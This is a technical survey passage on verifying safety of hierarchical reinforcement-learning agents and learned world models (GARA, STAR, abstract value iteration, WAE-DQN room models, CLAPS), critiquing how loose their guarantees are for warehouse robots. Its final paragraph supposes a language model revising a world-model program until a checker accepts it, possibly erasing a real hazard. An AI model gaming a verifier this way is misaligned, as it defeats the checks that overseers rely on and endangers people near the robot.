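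The number of variables could be a bigger obstacle than the stride. Halving a box once along every variable produces 16 boxes for the four-variable cartpole, but 16.8 million for a 24-number state like those in SLS². The world model that Nakamura and colleagues used on the real arm has 98,304 numbers per latent, so splitting in every direction is impossible. A coarse level would need a much smaller latent for this kind of verification to be practical, but shrinking the latent makes it more likely that safe and unsafe states map to the same one.

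Coarse predictors also make feedback harder to include in the proof. With a one-step model, the verifier recalculates the controller's action at every step, so the proof includes the corrections that keep the reachable set small. A coarse predictor that takes a fixed macro-action omits these corrections. If the predictor is instead trained on the results of a particular low-level controller, it includes them, but the proof then depends on that controller, as with Director's worker.

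If one coarse prediction replaced the 15 one-step predictions in a plan, the whole 5% allowance could go to that prediction, and the minimum number of calibration cases would fall from 299 to 19. Each case would be longer, a 15-step stretch from a separate run.

Whether the unchecked time within a stride matters depends on the specification. In the braking task, the distance to the obstacle can only decrease until the car stops. If the car has not reached the obstacle by the end of a stride, it cannot have hit it earlier in the stride, so a 2-second stride would need no coverage margin. The warehouse robot would still need its 3.5-metre coverage margin because its distance from a moving forklift can shrink and grow again within a stride.

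## Subgoals defined as sets of reachable states

Verifiers normally compute reachable sets to check a trained controller, but an agent can also compute them while it learns and use them to define its subgoals. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) describe such an agent, GARA, in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*. GARA's subgoals are regions with explicit boundaries, such as "the top-left corner of the maze, moving right", whereas Director gives its worker a single point in latent space. GARA's coarse model is a finite graph, with a node for each region and an arrow wherever the agent can get from one region to another. A model checker can search this graph exhaustively, but the result is reliable only if the arrows are correct.

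### How GARA tests a region

GARA's upper level picks a target region, and its lower level then acts for up to k steps to reach it. Let R_k(G, G′) be the set of states in which the agent can end up if it starts anywhere in region G and aims at region G′ for k steps. A shorter paper by the same group, *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023), requires that

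R_k(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R_k(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

GARA requires that either all starting states in G lead into the target set G′ or none do. If only some do, an arrow from G to G′ would be true for only part of G, so GARA splits G.

GARA begins with the whole state space as one region and uses a clustering algorithm to separate the states it has visited often from the others. After each later episode, it checks the pairs of regions it has just travelled between:

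1. It trains a small neural network, the *forward model*, to predict the state k steps later from the current state and the target region.
2. It waits until the network's error is steady, which Zadem and colleagues take as a sign that the lower level's behaviour has settled.
3. It passes the whole starting region to Ai2, a verification tool that calculates a set containing every state the network can predict from that region.
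4. It calculates what share of this set's volume lies inside the target. Above an upper threshold, the region counts as reaching the target, and below a lower threshold it counts as not reaching it. In between, GARA halves the region along one coordinate and repeats steps 3 and 4 on each half.

The thresholds are necessary because Ai2's set is larger than the true set of predictions, so a region could satisfy the property and still fail a strict test. But they also weaken the result, because with an upper threshold of 0.9, a tenth of the predicted set can lie outside the target.

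Splitting a region can also invalidate earlier reachability results. If G₀ reaches G₁ and GARA later splits G₁, the states reached from G₀ may fall in both halves. GARA leaves such cases for later episodes, so a verifier would have to recheck every reachability relation after the last split.

### One split in a two-room maze

Suppose a maze has two rooms side by side. The left room covers x from 0 to 2 metres, the right room covers x from 2 to 4, and both cover y from 0 to 4. The wall between them is open from y = 2 to y = 4. The robot travels 2 metres in k steps. When it aims at the right room from the upper half of the left room, it drives rightward through the opening. From the lower half, it first drives up until it is level with the opening.

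GARA starts with the two rooms as its regions. A robot that starts at (x, y) in the upper half ends at (x + 2, y), in the right room. One that starts in the lower half ends at (x, y + 2), still in the left room. Together, the endpoints cover x from 0 to 4 and y from 2 to 4, so half of the set lies in the target. This fraction falls between the thresholds for "not reaching" and "reaching", so GARA halves the left room.

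If GARA cuts at y = 2, the share is 100% for the upper half and 0% for the lower half, and the split is complete. The graph now shows that a robot in the lower left can reach the right room in two strides, through the upper left. If GARA cuts at x = 1 first, boxes around the endpoints of the two strips lie one third and two thirds inside the target. It then has to cut both strips again at y = 2, which leaves four regions instead of two.

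The volume test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot that starts in the lower half drives straight at the wall and stops with its centre 0.1 metres away. The endpoints then fit in a box from x = 1.9 to x = 4, and 95% of this box lies in the right room. With a threshold of 0.9, GARA would classify the whole left room as reaching the right room, although the robot fails from half of the starting positions. The failed runs all end in nearly the same place, so they add little to the box's volume.

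### GARA's experiments

Zadem and colleagues tested GARA in simulated mazes where the state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Each stride lasted up to 5 steps, and the agent earned a reward only at the exit. They ran each method 20 times.

In a U-shaped maze, GARA performed nearly as well as an agent with hand-made regions, while three agents that used individual states as goals failed to learn the task in the same time. GARA split the top-left corner into regions by velocity as well as position, because a robot already moving to the right in that corner could reach the other half of the maze more easily. A region can therefore specify velocity, which a still image of one of Director's goals cannot show.

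The regions were also useful in new mazes. GARA learned a four-room maze better when it started with the regions from the U-shaped maze than when it started from scratch. It split some of those regions further to fit the new walls. In a larger N-shaped maze, GARA outperformed the hand-made regions, which were too coarse in the middle section.

### STAR and its bound on lost performance

GARA can get stuck at the start. In the slides for a 2024 talk, Zadem (2024) explains that if the first regions are too hard to reach, GARA never refines them. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, address this with a three-layer agent called STAR:

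- The *Commander* picks a target region every 30 steps.
- The *Tutor* picks an easier intermediate state every 10 steps and earns more reward the closer the robot gets to the centre of the region.
- The *Controller* acts at every step and earns more reward the closer it gets to the Tutor's state.

For deterministic environments, Zadem and colleagues prove that a finite number of splits produces a partition in which each region on an optimal route reaches the next. The proof assumes that the starting partition has a suitable region around the final goal, that the lower level acts optimally, and that each split is correct. It doesn't cover regions the robot enters by mistake, which a safety proof would have to cover.

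They also bound how much reward the agent loses by aiming at regions instead of individual states. The reward at each step is the negative distance to the goal. Let R_max be the furthest the robot can move in one step and B the largest distance between two states in the same region. At both ends of each k-step stretch, the robot and an optimal robot are in the same region, so they are at most B apart. In between, they can drift apart for k/2 steps before they have to converge again, which adds at most k·R_max. With a discount factor γ and m stretches, the total loss is at most

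(k·R_max + B) (1 − γ^(mk+1)) / (1 − γ).

If the robot moved up to 0.1 units per step and the regions were 5 units across, the first factor would be 8 units for k = 30. The corridors of STAR's test maze are 8 units wide, so the bound allows the robot to be a corridor's width from the optimal route. The reward measures only distance to the goal, so a route with no loss could still pass through a hazard.

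The tests used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot from the earlier maze tests, whose state consists of 30 numbers. STAR divides the states into regions using only a few of these numbers, which the researchers choose. In Ant Maze, they are the x and y positions. Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a pit and cross it as a bridge, adds height. In Ant Maze Cam, where the robot has to face a camera to open the way, they are position and three orientation angles.

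Averaged over ten runs, STAR reached higher success rates in fewer steps than the four other agents, including GARA, which couldn't solve even Ant Maze. LESSON, another of the four, learns a latent from slowly changing features. Zadem and colleagues suggest LESSON failed in Ant Maze Cam because orientation can change quickly, so its latent may leave orientation out. H-JEPA's upper levels lose fast-changing detail in a similar way. STAR avoided the problem because the researchers had specified which coordinates mattered.

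### When the outcome depends on how the robot enters

In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2021), the user chooses the regions, such as the doorways in a grid of rooms. The agent learns a separate policy, or option, for each trip from one region to the next, then plans over the resulting graph.

Such a plan is reliable only if the graph is *Markov*, meaning that the chance of reaching the next region depends only on the current region and the chosen option. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't reverse. If it enters a doorway facing right, it can easily continue to the right, but if it enters facing left, it first has to turn around, which takes much longer. The region is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how the robot entered it. Each heading can't have its own region because there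 are infinitely many headings.

Average success rates can therefore mislead a planner. Suppose an option succeeds 99% of the time when the robot enters facing right and 40% when it enters facing left. If 90% of training runs enter facing right, the measured success rate is 93%. But if the planner's route always brings the robot in facing left, the option's success rate on that route is 40%.

A planner can fix this by remembering how the robot arrived. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead plan for the worst entry. For each region and option, their conservative algorithm, R-AVI, takes the lowest discounted probability of arriving in each next region, T_inf, and the lowest expected reward, R_inf, over all states in the region. It then solves

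V(region) = max over options [ R_inf + sum over next regions of T_inf · V(next region) ].

If each of four crossings succeeds at least 95% of the time, even from the worst entry point in its doorway, the robot completes the whole route at least 81% of the time.

They also bound how much worse this cautious plan can be than the best plan that uses the same options. For n regions, the loss is at most

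((1 − γ) ε_R + n ε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − n ε_T)).

Here ε_T is the largest difference in discounted arrival probability between the best and worst entries, and ε_R is the largest such difference in reward. The theorem requires n ε_T to be less than 1 − γ, which is very strict. With γ = 0.99 and ten regions, ε_T must be below 0.001. If a crossing takes 20 steps from the best entry and 21 from the worst, the difference is already 0.99²⁰ − 0.99²¹, or about 0.008. The theorem is therefore more useful for guiding the choice of regions, by favoring those whose states behave alike, than for producing a number for a safety case.

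Finding the exact worst entry is usually intractable with continuous states, and random samples can miss it. For most of their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore used a second algorithm, A-AVI, which has no guarantee. It plans with average outcomes, measures where the robot enters each region under that plan, retrains the options on those entries and plans again. Over ten runs per task, it clearly outperformed the other methods in mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, where the state was only a 2D position, and in Ant Fall. Without the repeated retraining, it performed poorly, and the robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, where the original training had rarely started it.

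The size of the regions also mattered. Doorways gave the best results, and regions covering whole rooms gave poor ones, probably because entering a room at one end leads to very different outcomes from entering at the other.

If GARA's property held exactly, it would remove this dependence for the arrows GARA approves, because the agent would reach the target from every entry state. STAR brings the dependence back because it defines regions using only some of the state's coordinates. In Ant Maze, a region includes every posture the robot can have at a given position. A robot that has flipped over is therefore in the same region as one that is walking, but the flipped robot may never reach the next region.

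### What the regions can support in a safety proof

Regions like these meet the stability requirement better than any latent in the systems above. A region defined as x between 4 and 8 metres keeps its meaning when engineers retrain the agent, but the arrows between regions don't, because they depend on the lower-level policy and on anything the coordinates leave out. Ant Fall's regions don't include the block's position, so the same two regions are connected only when the block bridges the pit.

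People might want to state safety rules in words. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tested four language models on a related task, turning route instructions into sequences of STAR's regions, and scored the results from 0 to 1. All four models scored 1 on the coarsest Ant Maze partition. On the finest, o3-mini scored 0.87 and Claude 3.7 scored 0.34. In Ant Fall, o3-mini did poorly on the part of the route after the robot moves the block. Newer models might do better, but the partition would still not record the block's position.

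Grounding is easy if the hazard depends only on coordinates that the regions use, because engineers can write down the unsafe set in metres. But GARA splits regions by what the robot can reach, not by what is safe. A robot half a metre from a forklift may reach the next region just as reliably as one 5 metres away, so both states can stay in the same region. To separate them, engineers would need to include the forklift's position in the coordinates and start with a partition that already divides safe from unsafe distances.

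A larger problem is that nobody has bounded the difference between the forward model and the robot, so Ai2's calculation is sound only for the model. Even when every predicted endpoint is at least 0.2 metres inside the target's edges, the real robot is certain to reach the target only if the model's error never exceeds 0.2 metres from any starting state in the region.

STAR's test, as printed in the paper's appendix, divides the overlap between the predicted set and the target by the volume of the target, not the predicted set, and accepts a value of 0.7 or more. A prediction can therefore pass even if most of the predicted set lies outside the target. A predicted set three times as large as the target would pass if it covered the target completely, although two thirds of it would lie outside.

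*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) builds the graph more carefully. It divides the state space into regions and uses learned bounds on the dynamics, instead of a single prediction, to calculate two sets for each region and action. One contains every region the system can reach and possibly others, while the second contains only reachable regions but may miss some. A safety proof must use the larger set, which makes the graph a sound abstraction if the learned bounds hold.

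Coverage between steps fails because the reachability property concerns only the state after k steps. A robot can satisfy the property even if it clips a shelf on the way to the target region. As with the forklift clearances, a speed limit gives some protection. With a 2-second stride and a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot stays within 1.5 metres of the starting or the target region. Engineers could enlarge both regions by 1.5 metres and check that they contain no fixed hazard. But in a narrow aisle the enlarged regions would include the shelves, and the check would fail.

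Two newer papers verify properties that cover the path to the goal. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization* (2025) certifies a starting state only if the computed reachable set stays within the safe states at every step and ends inside the goal. *From Global to Local* (2026) uses learned policies and value functions to identify *reach-avoid sets*, the states from which a system can safely reach a target within a time limit, and verifies these sets probabilistically. An arrow that met either condition would be much more useful than one of GARA's, but both methods require someone to define the safe states first.

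### Why image latents are harder to divide

Nobody appears to have extended GARA or STAR to image latents. Both methods need states whose coordinates have a known meaning. The number of regions can also grow quickly with dimension, as it can for the verifiers that split boxes of starting states. One cut along each coordinate of Ant's full state gives about a billion regions. GARA may need far fewer because it splits only where it has to, but Zadem and colleagues expect that boxes won't be enough in higher dimensions. Zadem also lists random and partially observed environments as open problems, both of which a robot that relies on a camera faces in a busy warehouse.

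Another problem with a box in latent space is that most of the latents inside it might not correspond to any real scene. Ai2 would still have to include them all, and the predictions for them could be arbitrary, so the check could fail even if every real state in the region reaches the target. Retraining the encoder would also change which states each region represents.

*Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* comes closer to set-valued goals for observations such as images. Its method learns a latent space in which an abstract goal can contain more concrete ones, so an agent can aim for a general situation without matching every pixel. However, the learned containment relation does not show whether a policy that starts in one goal will end up in another.

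## Learned room models composed by a planner with guarantees

An arrow in GARA's graph is either present or absent, but a robot crossing a busy warehouse succeeds only some of the time. A planner therefore needs a success probability for each arrow and a bound on its error. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) derive both from a learned latent model in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. They tested the method on a grid world and on images from the video game Doom. Their bound is mathematically valid but too loose to support a safety claim at the error levels they measured.

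### Rooms, doors and policies

Engineers supply a map, a graph whose nodes are rooms and whose edges are doors. In the paper's running example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse among forklifts, workers and other robots. The map is easy to draw, but nobody can write down how the traffic in each room will move. The method therefore models each room as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities are unknown, and a simulator of the room provides data.

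For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for leaving by that exit without entering a bad state, such as a collision. When the agent enters a room, the planner picks an exit, and the policy for that exit runs until the agent leaves. One decision by the planner can therefore cover any number of time steps. A policy sometimes fails or takes the agent through the wrong exit, so the planner needs a measure of how well each one works.

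The policy's *value* measures this as an average score over runs. A run scores γ^i if it leaves by the correct exit after i steps without entering a bad state, and 0 otherwise. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, a policy that always crosses the room in 20 steps has a value of 0.82, and one that does so 95% of the time and otherwise fails has a value of 0.78.

### Learning the model and the policy together

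An algorithm needs a small model with known probabilities to calculate a value exactly. The encoder therefore maps each state of the room to one of finitely many latent states, and the latent model gives the probability of moving from each latent state to each other one. The policy receives only the latent state. Solving such a model exactly is routine, but it would not be possible with THICK's real-valued contexts.

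An earlier method, WAE-MDP (for "Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP"), builds a finite latent model of an agent that has already finished training. The new method, WAE-DQN, trains the policy and the model at the same time. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the training loop:

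1. The agent encodes the current state, usually takes the action it rates highest for that latent, and stores the result.
2. The WAE-MDP part adjusts the encoder and the latent probabilities so that the model predicts stored transitions better.
3. The DQN part, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts the encoder and the action ratings so that they predict future reward better.

A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the targets for the third part, because training becomes unstable if the targets change with every update.

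The third part matters for safety because it encourages the encoder to keep information about hazards. H-JEPA's upper levels can reduce their loss by discarding information about anything that moves unpredictably. A WAE-DQN agent, however, loses reward when an adversary hits it, so it benefits from a latent that records the adversaries' positions.

### From one-step errors to an error in the value

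The bound depends on the *transition loss* L, which compares the latent model's predicted probability distribution over the next latent state with the real one. The real distribution comes from taking an action in the room and encoding the state that follows. The distance between the two is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the real room leads to "aisle clear" 90% of the time and "aisle blocked" 10% of the time, while the model predicts 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. L is the average distance over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs for a long time.

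Let Δ be the average gap between a state's true value and the value that the model assigns to its latent. One step later, two things can contribute to the gap. The next state has a gap of its own, which is again Δ on average, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The model may also move to a different latent than the real room does. This adds at most L on average, since values lie between 0 and 1. Both contributions are discounted by γ, so

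Δ ≤ γΔ + γL, and therefore Δ ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the bound is 99L. A loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which is nearly vacuous because two values cannot differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005.

If a latent model instead predicted ten steps at a time, with loss L′ per jump, the discount per jump would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the bound would become 0.904L′/(1 − 0.904), or about 9.5L′. This is tighter than 99L only if L′ is below about 10.5L. Chaining ten one-step predictions already gives a ten-step loss of at most 10L, so a jump with a loss of 10L would barely improve the bound. A jump with a loss of 2L would reduce it to about 19L. The model would also have to predict whether the robot hit anything during the ten steps.

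The bound on Δ averages over all visited states, but engineers usually want to know the value from the start of a run. Delgrange and colleagues obtain this by assuming that every run eventually ends in a reset state, from which the next run begins. If runs last 100 steps on average, the agent is in the reset state 1% of the time, and the gap there can be up to 100 times the average. With ξ for the share of time spent in the reset state, the gap at the start is at most

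L / (ξ(1 − γ)).

For ξ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 10,000L. Even if the model made a wrong transition only once in 10,000 steps, the bound would be vacuous.

### Estimating the loss from samples

Nobody knows the real room's probabilities, so nobody can calculate L directly. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it by running the policy in the simulator. After each transition, they look up the probability that the latent model had given to the latent that actually followed. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities:

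L̂ = 1 − (1/T) · Σ P̄(next latent | current latent, action).

With T ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) transitions drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution, the true L is below L̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a PAC guarantee. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, this takes about 15,000 transitions. Successive steps of one run do not count as independent draws.

The bound on the value magnifies sampling error, so it requires far more data. Under the paper's formula, determining the average value gap to within 0.1 at γ = 0.99 requires about 1.5 million transitions. The gap at the start of a run requires more than 18 billion, with runs of 100 steps and an estimated loss of 0.00001.

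L̂ also has a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose a forklift turns left or right with equal probability, and the model predicts those probabilities correctly. The true loss is 0, but L̂ is 0.5 because the model gave a probability of one half to whichever turn the forklift makes. According to the 2024 version, L can't be determined from samples alone, and L̂ instead estimates an upper bound on it. The guarantee stays valid, but in a room full of unpredictable traffic, L̂ will be large even for a perfect model.

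### How the planner combines the rooms

After training, the planner needs only a small model of the building. Each state records which room the agent has just entered and from which neighbour. A building with a 3 × 3 grid of rooms has 12 doors, so its model has 24 such states, plus one for failure. The actions are the available exits. For each action, the model sets the probability of reaching the next room to the value of the corresponding policy and assigns the remaining probability to failure.

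Using discounted values as probabilities gives the right answer because discounts multiply. A robot that crosses two rooms in 3 steps each scores γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶, which is the score for reaching the goal in 6 steps. Two rooms with values of 0.78 each give a value of 0.61 for the whole route. A standard algorithm then finds the best exit for every state.

The planner has to remember the entry direction because the right exit can depend on it. In one of the paper's examples, the policy for leaving to the right runs into a bad state if the agent came from one neighbouring room but is the correct choice if it came from another. The planner doesn't need to remember anything earlier, because the model assumes that the door alone determines the distribution of starting states in the new room. (Jothimurugan and colleagues, whose doorways had a similar problem, planned for the worst way to enter.)

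This assumption does not fully hold in the experiments. In the grid world, an agent that has lost two of its three lives enters the next room with one life, whichever door it uses, and adversaries can follow it in. The planner averages over such histories, so it may choose the same exit for an agent with all three lives as for one about to lose its last.

Room values also cover what happens between the planner's steps. A run scores 0 if the agent enters a bad state at any step between entering and leaving the room, so hitting a forklift halfway across lowers the room's value even though the planner has no state for the middle of the room. The coverage margin therefore depends on the length of a primitive step, as with Director, even if the crossing takes a minute. GARA's arrows, in contrast, concern only where the robot ends up.

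The drawback of this coverage is that the room model still predicts every primitive step, so one-step errors accumulate over long calculations. The planner's coarse model has few steps, but its probabilities come from those calculations.

### When the planner changes where the robot goes

The loss for each room is an average over the states the agent visited during training, when it started from positions the engineers chose. Under the planner, the agent starts at the doors the planner sends it through. A state that made up 0.1% of training steps might make up 10% of steps in operation, and the model's error there would count 100 times as much as it did in the training loss.

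Delgrange and colleagues prove that the room guarantees still carry over to the complete controller if training covered every state that the agent will visit under the planner. The gap between the true and predicted values of the whole task is then at most

(L_I + K · L_rooms) / (ξ(1 − γ)).

L_rooms is the average loss over the rooms and exits that the controller uses. L_I measures the error of a learned *entrance function*, which predicts the latent states in which the agent will enter each room. In the 2024 version, the researchers trained a network to make these predictions, using 25,600 examples collected while the agent picked exits at random. K accounts for the change in how often the agent visits each state.

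The theorem makes it possible to train each room's model separately, in parallel and before anyone has built a planner. But it proves only that a finite K exists. The 2024 version gives a formula for K when training and operation use the same set of starting states. The formula is the largest ratio between a starting state's probabilities in training and in operation, raised to the power of the number of states. With 1,000 states and a ratio of 1.01, the result is about 21,000. With a ratio of 2, it has more than 300 digits. The theorem shows that reducing the loss in every room eventually makes the planner's predictions accurate, but it doesn't provide a number that engineers could use in a safety case.

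### Results in a grid world and in Doom

The grid world had nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells and 11 adversaries that moved between them. Some followed the walls, some chased the agent and some moved at random. The Doom map had eight rooms and began with eight adversaries that pursued and attacked the agent. More appeared about every 60 steps. The Doom agent received a single video frame and its velocity, direction and health. In both environments, Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies, one for each direction, and used them in every room.

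The estimated losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom. At γ = 0.99, the corresponding bounds on the average value gap range from 32 to 77, although the gap can't exceed 1. The adversaries' random movement probably accounts for part of these losses, but the estimate can't separate it from the model's errors.

The table compares the planner's predictions with what happened when the agent ran. The researchers increased the number of adversaries and, in the grid world, the number of rooms, without retraining the policies or latent models.

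| Environment | Adversaries | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
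| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions were within 4% of the observed values with 8 and 14 adversaries. With 20, the prediction was 26% too high, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the observed value. The latent model was thus much better than guaranteed. The map, policies and latent models stayed the same, so the predictions fell with more adversaries presumably because the entrance function reflected the more crowded rooms.

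In the grid world, the predictions were too high by factors of 1.8 to about 760. The paper calls them consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed discounted value and the share of successful runs. But the planner predicts the discounted value, so its predictions should match the observed discounted value.

Much of the error may come from predicting time badly rather than collisions. With nine rooms and three lives, 70% of runs succeeded, so an observed value of 0.010 means that a successful run took roughly 420 steps. A predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to about 83 steps if every run succeeds, and fewer if some fail. The latent model apparently predicted that the agent would cross the rooms much faster than it did. A safety engineer would want separate estimates of how often the agent collides and how long it takes, which a single discounted value can't provide.

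The paper suggests that predictions were better in Doom because the losses were lower there. Two environments provide little evidence for this, and the losses for the downward direction were almost identical (0.481 in both).

The baseline was an ordinary DQN agent trained on the whole nine-room grid. It had three lives instead of one and five times as many steps per run, and it earned extra reward for moving closer to the goal. It learned to run into fewer adversaries but not to reach the goal. This supports the claim that dividing the task into rooms makes it learnable. But the DQN agent did not have the map, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the latent models.

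### Discounting and rare hazards

Since γ^i is never more than 1, a policy's value can't exceed its success probability. A proof that the value is at least 0.99 would also prove a success rate of at least 99%. But at γ = 0.99, a flawless trip of 300 steps has a value of only 0.05. Raising γ to 0.99997 would increase this to 0.99, but the average-gap bound would then be about 33,000L. For the bound to guarantee a gap below 0.01, the loss L would have to be under 3 in 10 million. Estimating L to within 1 in 10 million would take about 150 trillion transitions.

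A model can make a serious mistake even when the bound on its average gap is tight. Suppose the shortcut has the same latent whether or not a forklift is hidden behind a rack. The robot faces the empty shortcut on 1% of its steps and the hidden forklift on 0.01%, and in the second case it collides on the next step. The model with the lowest loss predicts that the shortcut is always clear, because predicting even a small chance of collision would add more loss in the frequent case than it would remove in the rare one. If the model is perfect everywhere else, L is 0.0001 and the bound on the average gap is 0.0099. An engineer might accept that bound even though the prediction is completely wrong whenever the forklift is there.

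The 2024 version includes a bound that applies to this situation. If two states s₁ and s₂ share a latent, their true values differ by at most

(L/(1 − γ)) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. So training pushes states on the same fiber towards similar values, but only if the agent visits them often. For the shortcut, the bound is 101, which allows any difference at all.

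The method assumes that the encoder never gives a bad state and an acceptable one the same latent. The hidden forklift doesn't violate this assumption, because neither scene is bad until the collision happens. The assumption is easy to satisfy in simulation, since the simulator records when the agent has been hit and can attach that fact to the latent as a label. The label also keeps its meaning after retraining and removes the need to search the latent space for a forbidden region. A robot in a real warehouse would have to recognize bad states from its sensors, and the theorem includes no term for recognition errors.

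The theorem also compares the latent model with the environment that produced the samples. If that environment was a simulator, engineers need a separate argument that real forklifts behave like simulated ones. Delgrange and colleagues note that blocking some of a trained policy's actions, as a safety filter added afterwards would, can break the guarantees made for that policy. The filtered policy would visit different states, so engineers would have to estimate its loss and value again.

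The need for a map is a smaller obstacle. Warehouses have floor plans, and the paper describes the map as a mild requirement that future research could relax.

### CLAPS and certificates on known dynamics

CLAPS (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2023) also learns low-level policies and combines them into a controller with a formal guarantee. It avoids the averaging problem by attaching to each policy a *supermartingale*, a function of the environment's state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next.

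Suppose such a function is never negative, is at most 1 where the robot starts, and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. Then the robot's chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, because a higher chance would require the function's expected value to exceed 1 at some point, which is impossible. This bound holds from every starting state where the function is at most 1, however rarely the robot starts there, and it involves no discounting.

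Checking that the expected value never rises requires knowing the probabilities of the next state. According to Delgrange and colleagues, CLAPS assumes this knowledge, while their own method needs only a simulator. In the 2024 version, they add that the obstacles in CLAPS are static, whereas the adversaries in the grid world move between rooms. CLAPS also takes its high-level structure from the logical specification instead of a map of the building.

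Such a certificate would give much stronger assurance than a bound on an average for a robot with well-understood motors and brakes moving among parked forklifts. If the forklifts move in ways nobody can model, the condition cannot be checked directly. One could build a supermartingale on a learned latent model, but model error could make its true expected value rise, so the proof would again need an error bound. An average error like L would not be enough, because the condition must hold in every state.

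### A proposal for models that track their own reliability

In his 2026 paper on foundation world models, Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed. He proposes estimating the error locally, updating the estimate as the robot collects data, and using it to limit how far ahead the robot may plan with the model. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it, even if the average error over the building was tiny.

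This would address the averaging problem if the robot can tell that it lacks data. But if the shortcut with a hidden forklift has the same latent as an empty one, the robot will seem to know the place well when judged by its visits per latent.

Under the proposal, the agent would also keep a set of world models consistent with its data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model. Delgrange says that existing versions of this idea need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces. Newer theorems extend the idea to deep reinforcement learning, but without a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

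He also wants agents to translate specifications such as "deliver the package and never collide" into rewards. Learning from standard temporal logic is intractable in general, so he recommends discounted logics, for which PAC guarantees are possible. Discounting would make learning easier, but it would again be difficult to read a safety probability from a discounted value.

The most ambitious component uses a language model to write new world models while the robot operates. If a corridor were blocked, for example, the language model would write a short program describing the new situation, and a model checker would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples. The language model would revise the program until it passed. The robot would then plan with it, collect more data and repeat the process.

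A program that passes such a check satisfies the specification, but it may still describe the corridor wrongly. The robot would have only a few observations to compare the program with, and a language model that revises a program until the checker accepts it could remove a real hazard from the description. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that drift in the abstraction or specification can amplify errors. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so whether these components would work together remains untested.
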